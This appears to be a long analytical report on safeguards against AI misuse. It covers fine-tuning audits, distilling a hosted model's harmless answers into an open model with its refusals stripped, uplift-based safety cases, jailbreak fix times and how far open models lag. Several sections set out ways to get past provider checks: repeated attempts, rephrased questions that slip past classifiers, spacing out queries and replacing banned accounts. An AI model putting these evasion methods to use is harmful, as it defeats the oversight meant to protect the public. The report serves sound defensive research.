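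The 56.2% figure is less precise than it looks. The researchers audited each of the 13 models 20 times, so the five harmless jobs supplied 100 audits, and 1% of those is a single audit. With no false alarms allowed, the same agent caught only 6.2% of attacks. A different system, which ran ten audits with fewer tools and had another agent review them, caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm. Five harmless datasets are too few to predict how often either system would block real customers.

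Even an actual false alarm rate of 1% could be a problem for a large service. If one job in a thousand is malicious, then out of 10,000 jobs the agent would catch five or six of the ten attacks and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Roughly 95% of the flagged customers would be innocent, so the provider would need people to review the cases before banning anyone. Some of the innocent customers' models might still be unsafe to deploy, because harmless fine-tuning sometimes accidentally weakens refusals.

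An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, 68% of attackers would get a model through within two attempts and 82% within three. The average attacker would need 2.3 attempts, which at $50 each comes to about $114. Detection at this rate raises the cost significantly only if the attacker also loses a hard-to-replace account with each failure. Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the agent caught some kinds of attack far more often than others, and an informed attacker would choose one it tends to miss.

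After fine-tuning, the attacker still has to send the model harmful requests, which the provider can log and check with classifiers. This is an advantage over open weights, but it depends on which models the provider monitors closely. OpenAI describes an enforcement process for GPT-5 and later models, but in June 2026 its *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only models from the older GPT-4.1 family. Under the GPT-5 process, an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets errors and a warning, then loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. That would be long enough for someone who needed only a few answers.

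The provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model at any time. OpenAI is scheduled to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. Although these are routine retirements, anyone who removed GPT-4.1's safeguards in 2025 will lose the modified model.

Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a provider with control over the process, so they don't constrain someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

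### Fine-tuning services in 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and in January 2027 it will stop new jobs for the remaining customers. OpenAI's timeline does not list security as a reason, but the closure will still stop ordinary customers from fine-tuning its newer models.

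Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud also offers training on customers' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with scoring rules that customers write. Its overview of these options mentions no screening of training data, though Google may have added some since Murphy and colleagues found none in 2025.

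The November announcement covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though Google released several stronger Gemini 4 models that month. Limiting fine-tuning to weaker models is a simple safeguard that works even if every other check fails, because an attacker can unlock only the abilities the model has. This safeguard becomes less useful as the weaker models improve.

### Harmless answers as training material

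An attacker can avoid a provider's fine-tuning checks by training a different model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) started with open models whose refusals other people had already removed. These models would attempt dangerous tasks but often answered poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned them on a stronger hosted model's answers to harmless questions in a related field.

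Most of the experiments used about 5,000 questions, and the main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers filtered the questions to exclude material directly useful for the dangerous tasks, then tested the open models on the same eight tasks that Anthropic had used to evaluate its Constitutional Classifiers.

This method relies on related tasks sharing skills. An open model may know many of the relevant facts but put them together badly or leave out important details. Training it on thousands of the hosted model's careful answers in the same field can reduce these problems, and some of the improvement carries over to questions the hosted model would have refused.

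### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the distance between the weak and strong models. Let m be a score for the quality of a model's answers. W is the open model before training, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. The performance gap recovered is

(m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Suppose the open model scores 20 before training and 40 afterwards, and the strong model scores 70. The open model has recovered 20 points of the 50-point gap, or 40%. A result of 0 means that training made no difference, and a negative result means that it lowered the open model's score. The result exceeds 100% if the trained model outscores the strong one.

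The best result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teacher was close to this example. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap on average across the eight tasks. The smallest of the four open models, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 24.7%.

The open models improved slightly at best, and some got worse, when they trained on their own answers to similar questions or on text from open textbooks. The textbook text had 14 million tokens, more than the 9.7 million in the main dataset. These results suggest that the hosted model supplied something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

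The gain depended heavily on the training material. All results in this table are for Llama 3.3 70B, measured against the same unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training material | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, main dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers, second dataset in the same field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Answers about biology | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
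| Answers about a more distant branch of the field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.2% |
| Harmful answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers | Claude Opus 4 | 71.1% |

The weak results from more distant subjects are mildly encouraging for providers. A provider might prevent most of the gain by restricting only one area of science, although many legitimate customers work in it.

Training on harmful answers produced a gain of 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for harmless ones, so the safeguards cut the gain by about a third by forcing the attacker to use harmless material. This may understate their effect, because a real attacker would have kept the harmful examples that the researchers removed for overlapping with the subjects of the eight test tasks.

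A better teacher more than made up for that loss, as harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 produced a larger gain than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For both Anthropic and OpenAI models, the gain increased with each new release the researchers tried as teacher. On one task, the model trained on Opus 4's answers recovered about 180% of the gap, so it did better than the unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

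But these percentages compare every trained model with the same older model. In the example above, recovering 71.1% would raise the open model's score from 20 to about 56. If the newer teacher would score 90 without its safeguards, the open model would have closed only 51% of the gap between them. The open model becomes more dangerous, but it may remain well behind the best hosted models.

Adding data also improved performance, but on some tasks the gains stopped after 500 examples, while on others they continued up to 10,000, the largest number tested. An attacker can therefore improve the result on some tasks just by asking more harmless questions.

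### Why so few queries are hard to stop

Five thousand exchanges is very little traffic. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, the average account made about 670 exchanges, so eight such accounts would have been enough. One account at Claude Fable 5.2's lowest standard limit could produce 9.7 million tokens in 97 minutes. At $25 per million, those tokens would cost about $240, less than half the smallest monthly spending cap.

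Training costs little more. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the data with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about three hours on one chip, or $11 at $4 an hour. Several passes on less efficient equipment might cost a few hundred dollars.

Rate limits would have little effect. An attacker could spread the 5,000 questions over a year by asking fewer than 14 a day, and even under a cap of 100 a day, could finish in 50 days with one account.

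Classifiers judge each exchange by its content, which here is harmless, so this method need not raise any flags.

The researchers found it hard to avoid flags when they tried the method on the classifier-guarded system that Anthropic had opened to public attack. The system refused 99.92% of their original questions, which were harmless, because its classifiers blocked even very basic questions in the field. The researchers then wrote questions on less obviously related subjects, about 13,500 of them judging by their procedure. After they discarded refusals and irrelevant material, 4,035 answers remained.

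Training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers collected by the original method from the same model without classifiers. The classifiers made the data harder to collect but no less useful. Someone who triggered thousands of refusals on a commercial service would probably attract attention, a risk the researchers did not face.

Later classifiers, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, may be easier to get past in this way because they block far fewer harmless questions. This is much better for customers, but it also lets through more of an attacker's harmless questions.

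Monitoring across queries seems more promising. Thousands of similar questions in one narrow field might resemble an attempt at distillation, and a provider could ask the customer to explain the questions or prove their identity. But a student, a research group or a company building its own specialised model could produce a similar pattern.

### The need for an open model

The attack depends on an open-weights model as well as the hosted one. The hosted model never answers a dangerous question, so the attacker needs a second model that will, and that they can train and use without being monitored. If they trained it through a provider's service instead, the training data might pass every check, but they would still have to remove the model's refusals and then send their dangerous questions to a company that keeps logs.

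The open model also has knowledge from pretraining. If its developer had filtered the dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, training on the harmless answers might add less dangerous capability. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not test this.

Neither company can see the whole attack. The hosted model's provider sees ordinary questions, and the open model's developer sees nothing after the download. Banning the account after training is over does not affect the trained model. Someone who jailbreaks the hosted model instead gets better answers, because they come directly from the stronger model, but loses access to them when the provider fixes the weakness.

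### How far the results can be trusted

These experiments used old models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 both dating from 2024. The strongest open models are now only months behind the best hosted ones, so someone could probably get better help today by removing the refusals from a recent open model than Kaunismaa and colleagues got from their trained Llama. It is unclear whether training on a hosted model's answers would improve a recent open model as much. The trend with stronger teachers suggests it might, but a model that already handles the field well has less to learn.

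The grading is also open to question, because nobody carried out the procedures. The researchers had an AI judge compare parts of each answer with reference answers from strong models. On 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks, the judge agreed with human experts about which was better 88% of the time, compared with 72% for always choosing the longer answer. When the researchers planted realistic errors in good answers, the judge detected only about half of them. An older method that counted technical keywords detected about a tenth, and it put Llama's gain at 61.5%, compared with 38.8% under the AI judge.

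Some of the reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model trained on its answers might have scored well partly because its own answers resembled the references. But training on answers about other subjects, which had much the same length and format, gave weaker results, so imitating the style can't account for most of the gain.

Recovering 40% of the gap in the main experiment does not mean that 40% of the dangerous procedures would work, because a single wrong step can ruin an otherwise sound procedure. A modest improvement in the score might make no practical difference to a novice, or it might reflect the one detail that an expert lacked. The experiments cannot distinguish between these cases.

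Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that hosted providers could reserve detailed scientific help for customers they have vetted. They also suggest that open developers test, before releasing a model, how much it improves when trained on a hosted model's answers. This test is difficult to do well because an attacker can train the open model years later on answers from a hosted model that does not yet exist.

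## From attacker effort to an estimate of risk

To judge whether a model is safe enough to offer, a company needs to know more than how many hours, queries or dollars an attack takes. Needing seven hours to jailbreak a model might deter almost all attackers from a project if the model would save them a day, but hardly any if it would save them a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate expected harm from the effort an attack requires.

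A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical company whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company sets a threshold for harm, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year, and has to show that offering the assistant adds less than that. The attacker is a novice, meaning someone working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt is a project on which the novice spends more than two weeks.

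### The parts of the calculation

Specialists in the type of harm first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Red teamers, who are paid to get past the assistant's safeguards, then try to get it to answer them. They can take the requests in any order and word them however they like. The company grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. It then plots how many requests each red teamer had fulfilled over time. A slow, steady climb suggests that every request needed its own jailbreak, while a long flat stretch followed by a jump suggests a universal one. The company combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long other people would take.

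Bans would leave the red teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic, so the company leaves their accounts open. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. For example, if a red teamer spends 40 hours on the requests and would have lost eight accounts, and replacing each account takes 20 hours, the total is 200 hours.

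Experts also estimate a novice's chance of success after any amount of time, once with no assistant and once with an assistant that has no safeguards. The company then delays the second curve by the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests per day that a novice would make to an unrestricted assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. At three requests a day, 90 requests would take 30 days. If evasion takes another 25 days, the novice's chance of success after 55 days equals that of someone who has had an unrestricted assistant for 30.

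The last estimate is the willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), which describes how much time different people would put into an attempt before giving up. With a attempts per year and an average damage of D per success, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates this once for the assistant with its safeguards and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below the threshold. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unrestricted assistant, evidently by mistake.)

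### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 novices each make one attempt a year. Sixty give up after 100 hours, 30 after 400 and ten after 1,000. Each novice's chance of success rises by one percentage point per 1,000 hours of work without the assistant, and by ten points with unrestricted access to it. Each success causes $50 million of damage, and the company's threshold is $100 million a year.

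Without the assistant, the expected number of successes per year is

60 × 0.1% + 30 × 0.4% + 10 × 1% = 0.28

Now suppose safeguards add 200 hours. The 60 people who stop at 100 hours never get past them, so they do only as well as they would without the assistant. The next 30 have 200 hours left, which gives them a 2% chance, and the last ten have 800 hours left, which gives them an 8% chance. The total is 1.46 successes, an uplift of 1.18, or $59 million, so the company can offer the assistant.

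Someone with open weights might need two hours to remove the refusals or find a copy without them. The three groups then have 98, 398 and 998 hours left, and the total is 2.78 successes. The uplift is 2.50 successes, or $125 million, which is over the threshold.

The table shows how the uplift changes if people persist for different lengths of time.

| How long the 100 people persist | Safeguards add 200 hours | Open weights add 2 hours |
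|---|---|---|
| 60 for 100 hours, 30 for 400, 10 for 1,000 | $59 million | $125 million |
| All for 280 hours | $26 million | $125 million |
| All for 100 hours | $0 | $44 million |
| All for 1,000 hours | $350 million | $449 million |

The first two rows both average 280 hours, but the uplift with safeguards is more than twice as high in the first. The ten most persistent people account for 59% of that uplift. Even the open weights would pass if everyone gave up after 100 hours, and even the safeguarded assistant would fail if everyone persisted for 1,000. Experts have little evidence for estimating this distribution of effort, because few people attempt such projects and those who do are unlikely to discuss them.

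The result is also sensitive to the ban evaluation. If attackers could buy accounts and replace each banned one in 15 minutes, the 200 hours in the earlier example would fall to 42. The uplift in the first row would then be $105 million, just over the threshold, even though jailbreaks would be no easier to find.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A company can allow for the uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism leads to false alarms and needless costs.

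### Red teamers and novices

The safety case requires red teamers to be more competent, on average, than the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large bonuses for success, give them no shares in the company and drop those who perform much worse than the others. A public bounty would bring in more people. Red teamers also have an easier task than real attackers, because they can start with the easiest requests and see a score for each answer.

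A company's red team is much smaller than the group of people who look for jailbreaks after a release, and the best of those people may be more skilled than anyone on the team. Clymer and colleagues reply that testing should continue for as long as the assistant is available, with red teamers free to spend months on an attack, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. This helps with attacks that become public or go on sale, but less with attacks that someone discovers and keeps private.

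Attackers may also choose a route to harm that the experts did not list, especially in hacking, which offers many routes. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing on a task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work, because people who cannot get help with it probably cannot get help with other harmful tasks either.

Limiting the argument to novices leaves out criminal groups, governments and experts working alone. The company has to show separately that its assistant does not add too much risk by helping them, and the paper relies on expert assessment of capability tests to do this. This approach may be reasonable for some biological threats, if specialists gain little from the assistant, but it is harder to accept for hacking, where many skilled criminals could use an assistant to work faster.

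A budget of $30,000 may also buy more than it did in 2025. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, Firefox security fixes that the browser's developer had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing per attack, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. A novice with $30,000 could pay for 30 such attacks, though the experimenters were not novices. The uplift model includes only time, so a company would have to estimate how many hours the novice's money could save.

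### Shared jailbreaks and the time to fix them

The formula treats attempts as independent, but one person who publishes a universal jailbreak can reduce the 200 hours each attacker needs to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen. Their hypothetical company pays people to report jailbreaks and buys any on black markets that a novice could afford.

They also simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. Attempts start at random times, and people partway through a project when the safeguards fail keep their progress and continue as if they had an unrestricted assistant. Since these projects take a long time, successes increase gradually, and in the example run the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The company promises to correct the problem within one month of detecting it, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme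 case, restricting access.

The three months come from example settings, so they illustrate the method but do not show what margin a real company would have. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, although news of one could prompt more people to try. The month begins only when the company learns of the problem.

The company makes smaller repairs faster, retraining the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This is hard to test because a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update. So Clymer and colleagues have the company also update after every three fulfilled requests during the test. They justify this by assuming that experts have judged a novice unable to benefit from more than three answers a day.

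That premise seems weak, because answers remain useful after the jailbreak is fixed. A novice with a new jailbreak could ask 90 questions in an afternoon and use the answers over the following month, even if the jailbreak were fixed the next morning. The fix would still prevent follow-up questions about problems that arise later, when a novice may most need help.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if the assistant could help someone cause harm within days. They also find the argument hard to make when a few answers are enough to do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. Their method therefore suits long projects with many steps, which are also the ones that bans and repeated refusals hinder most.

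### Why released weights cannot be patched

In the invented example, a universal jailbreak that worked for a month would add roughly 0.11 successes, or $5.6 million, before the company fixed it. The open weights would add $125 million every year for as long as people find them useful. Releasing a corrected version would not change the copies people already have, and later improvements in the tools for removing refusals would work on those copies too.

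The safety case depends on the claim that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That claim is plausible while the weights are secret, but it becomes false once anyone can download them. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without safeguards for the rest of its useful life.

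Government testers treat the refusals of open models as a minor obstacle. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks and that testers overcame this by asking again. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (Z.ai), resisted jailbreak prompts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats the results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests covered only prompts and not changes to the weights.

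Society can still reduce the harm after a release by other means. One that Clymer and colleagues mention is using AI to find and fix flaws in important software. In their formula, such measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. Halving the average damage in the example would reduce the uplift from the open weights to about $63 million, below the threshold. But the model's developer usually can't control whether anyone takes these measures.

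### When an open model can do the same

Attackers could still use other models if the hosted assistant didn't exist, and this can greatly change the estimate. Suppose novices can already download an equally capable model and strip its refusals in two hours. They would then achieve 2.78 successes a year even without the hosted assistant. Offering the assistant with no safeguards would raise this to 2.80, so its safeguards prevent only 0.02 successes a year, worth $1 million. If no open model existed, the same safeguards would prevent 1.34 successes a year, worth $67 million.

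A weaker open model makes much less difference. If it raised the chance of success by five percentage points per 1,000 hours instead of ten, and each attacker used whichever model helped them more, the hosted assistant's safeguards would still prevent about $55 million of damage a year. The value of limiting a hosted model therefore depends on how far the best open model lags behind it.

Price is unlikely to deter attackers from using open models. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' own prices for hosted access, but an attacker who wanted to avoid monitoring would have to run the model privately, at a different cost.

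### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag behind closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on its general capability index since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag on a different index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

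Several groups have also measured hacking ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October. More recently, the UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally well in simulated attacks. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model released in June, roughly five months before Kimi's weights came out.

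| Tester | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
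| UK AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. On the other hand, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its estimates may slightly understate what they can do.

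### Whether the lag is the same for every danger

If the lag were the same for every ability, a provider could say that limits on its newest model delay attackers by about four to seven months. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking as "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time.

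But a single figure can't show how much the gap varies, even within hacking. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each tested a specific skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, a joint British and American study scored Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 32.2% for hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

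A single closed model can also suddenly widen open models' lag. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. But the lag can be smaller in dangerous subjects than in general ability. CAISI judged this to be true of GLM-5.2 in hacking, compared with the leading closed models.

None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer than in hacking, and it could change if developers start filtering biological material out of their training data. A provider would have to measure the lag for each danger separately to know how much time its limits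 gain.

### What the delay is worth

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how a delay can help defenders. In April 2026 the company gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it too can build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI and Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

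In the invented example, safeguards that prevent $67 million of damage a year would prevent $28 million if an equally capable open model arrived after five months. This estimate leaves out whatever defenders repair during those five months. If the closed company stays ahead, each stronger model also starts a new delay, so attackers without access to that model remain several months behind.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that such delays matter as much as many safety researchers believe. Lambert had argued that if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". More than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, there was little public evidence of a great change. Then so many serious software vulnerabilities came to light that people began to speak of "Black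 October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and to thinking that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent period.

Lambert argues in part that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page. In the uplift model, this means the chance of success or the damage per success is lower than the alarming forecasts assumed. Each month of delay would then be worth less, but open weights would still give an attacker more help than a well-guarded hosted model of the same ability.

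### Access by identity

Providers increasingly check who a customer is to decide which safeguards apply. Project Glasswing is one example, and Ament and colleagues mention OpenAI's Daybreak as a similar project. Government testers can get access with even fewer restrictions. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the surrounding safeguards turned off, while the companies kept those safeguards on for the public.

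Toh and Jain would extend this principle to all AI systems by sorting them into three tiers. Anyone could use and download systems meant for learning, even anonymously. More capable systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, with full records of their use and no public release of the weights. They prefer an independent body to set the tiers, because developers who classify their own models face no outside checks, and thresholds set in law are slow to change.

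Vetting can make strict safeguards less of a burden on legitimate users. A provider can block nearly all detailed virology questions from unknown customers if university virologists have another way to get answers, an arrangement that Clymer and colleagues also describe. An outsider who wants to evade the safeguards then also needs time to pass as a virologist or take over a virologist's account. Blocking unknown customers also makes vetted accounts more valuable to thieves, and a dishonest member of an approved organisation has few safeguards left to evade.
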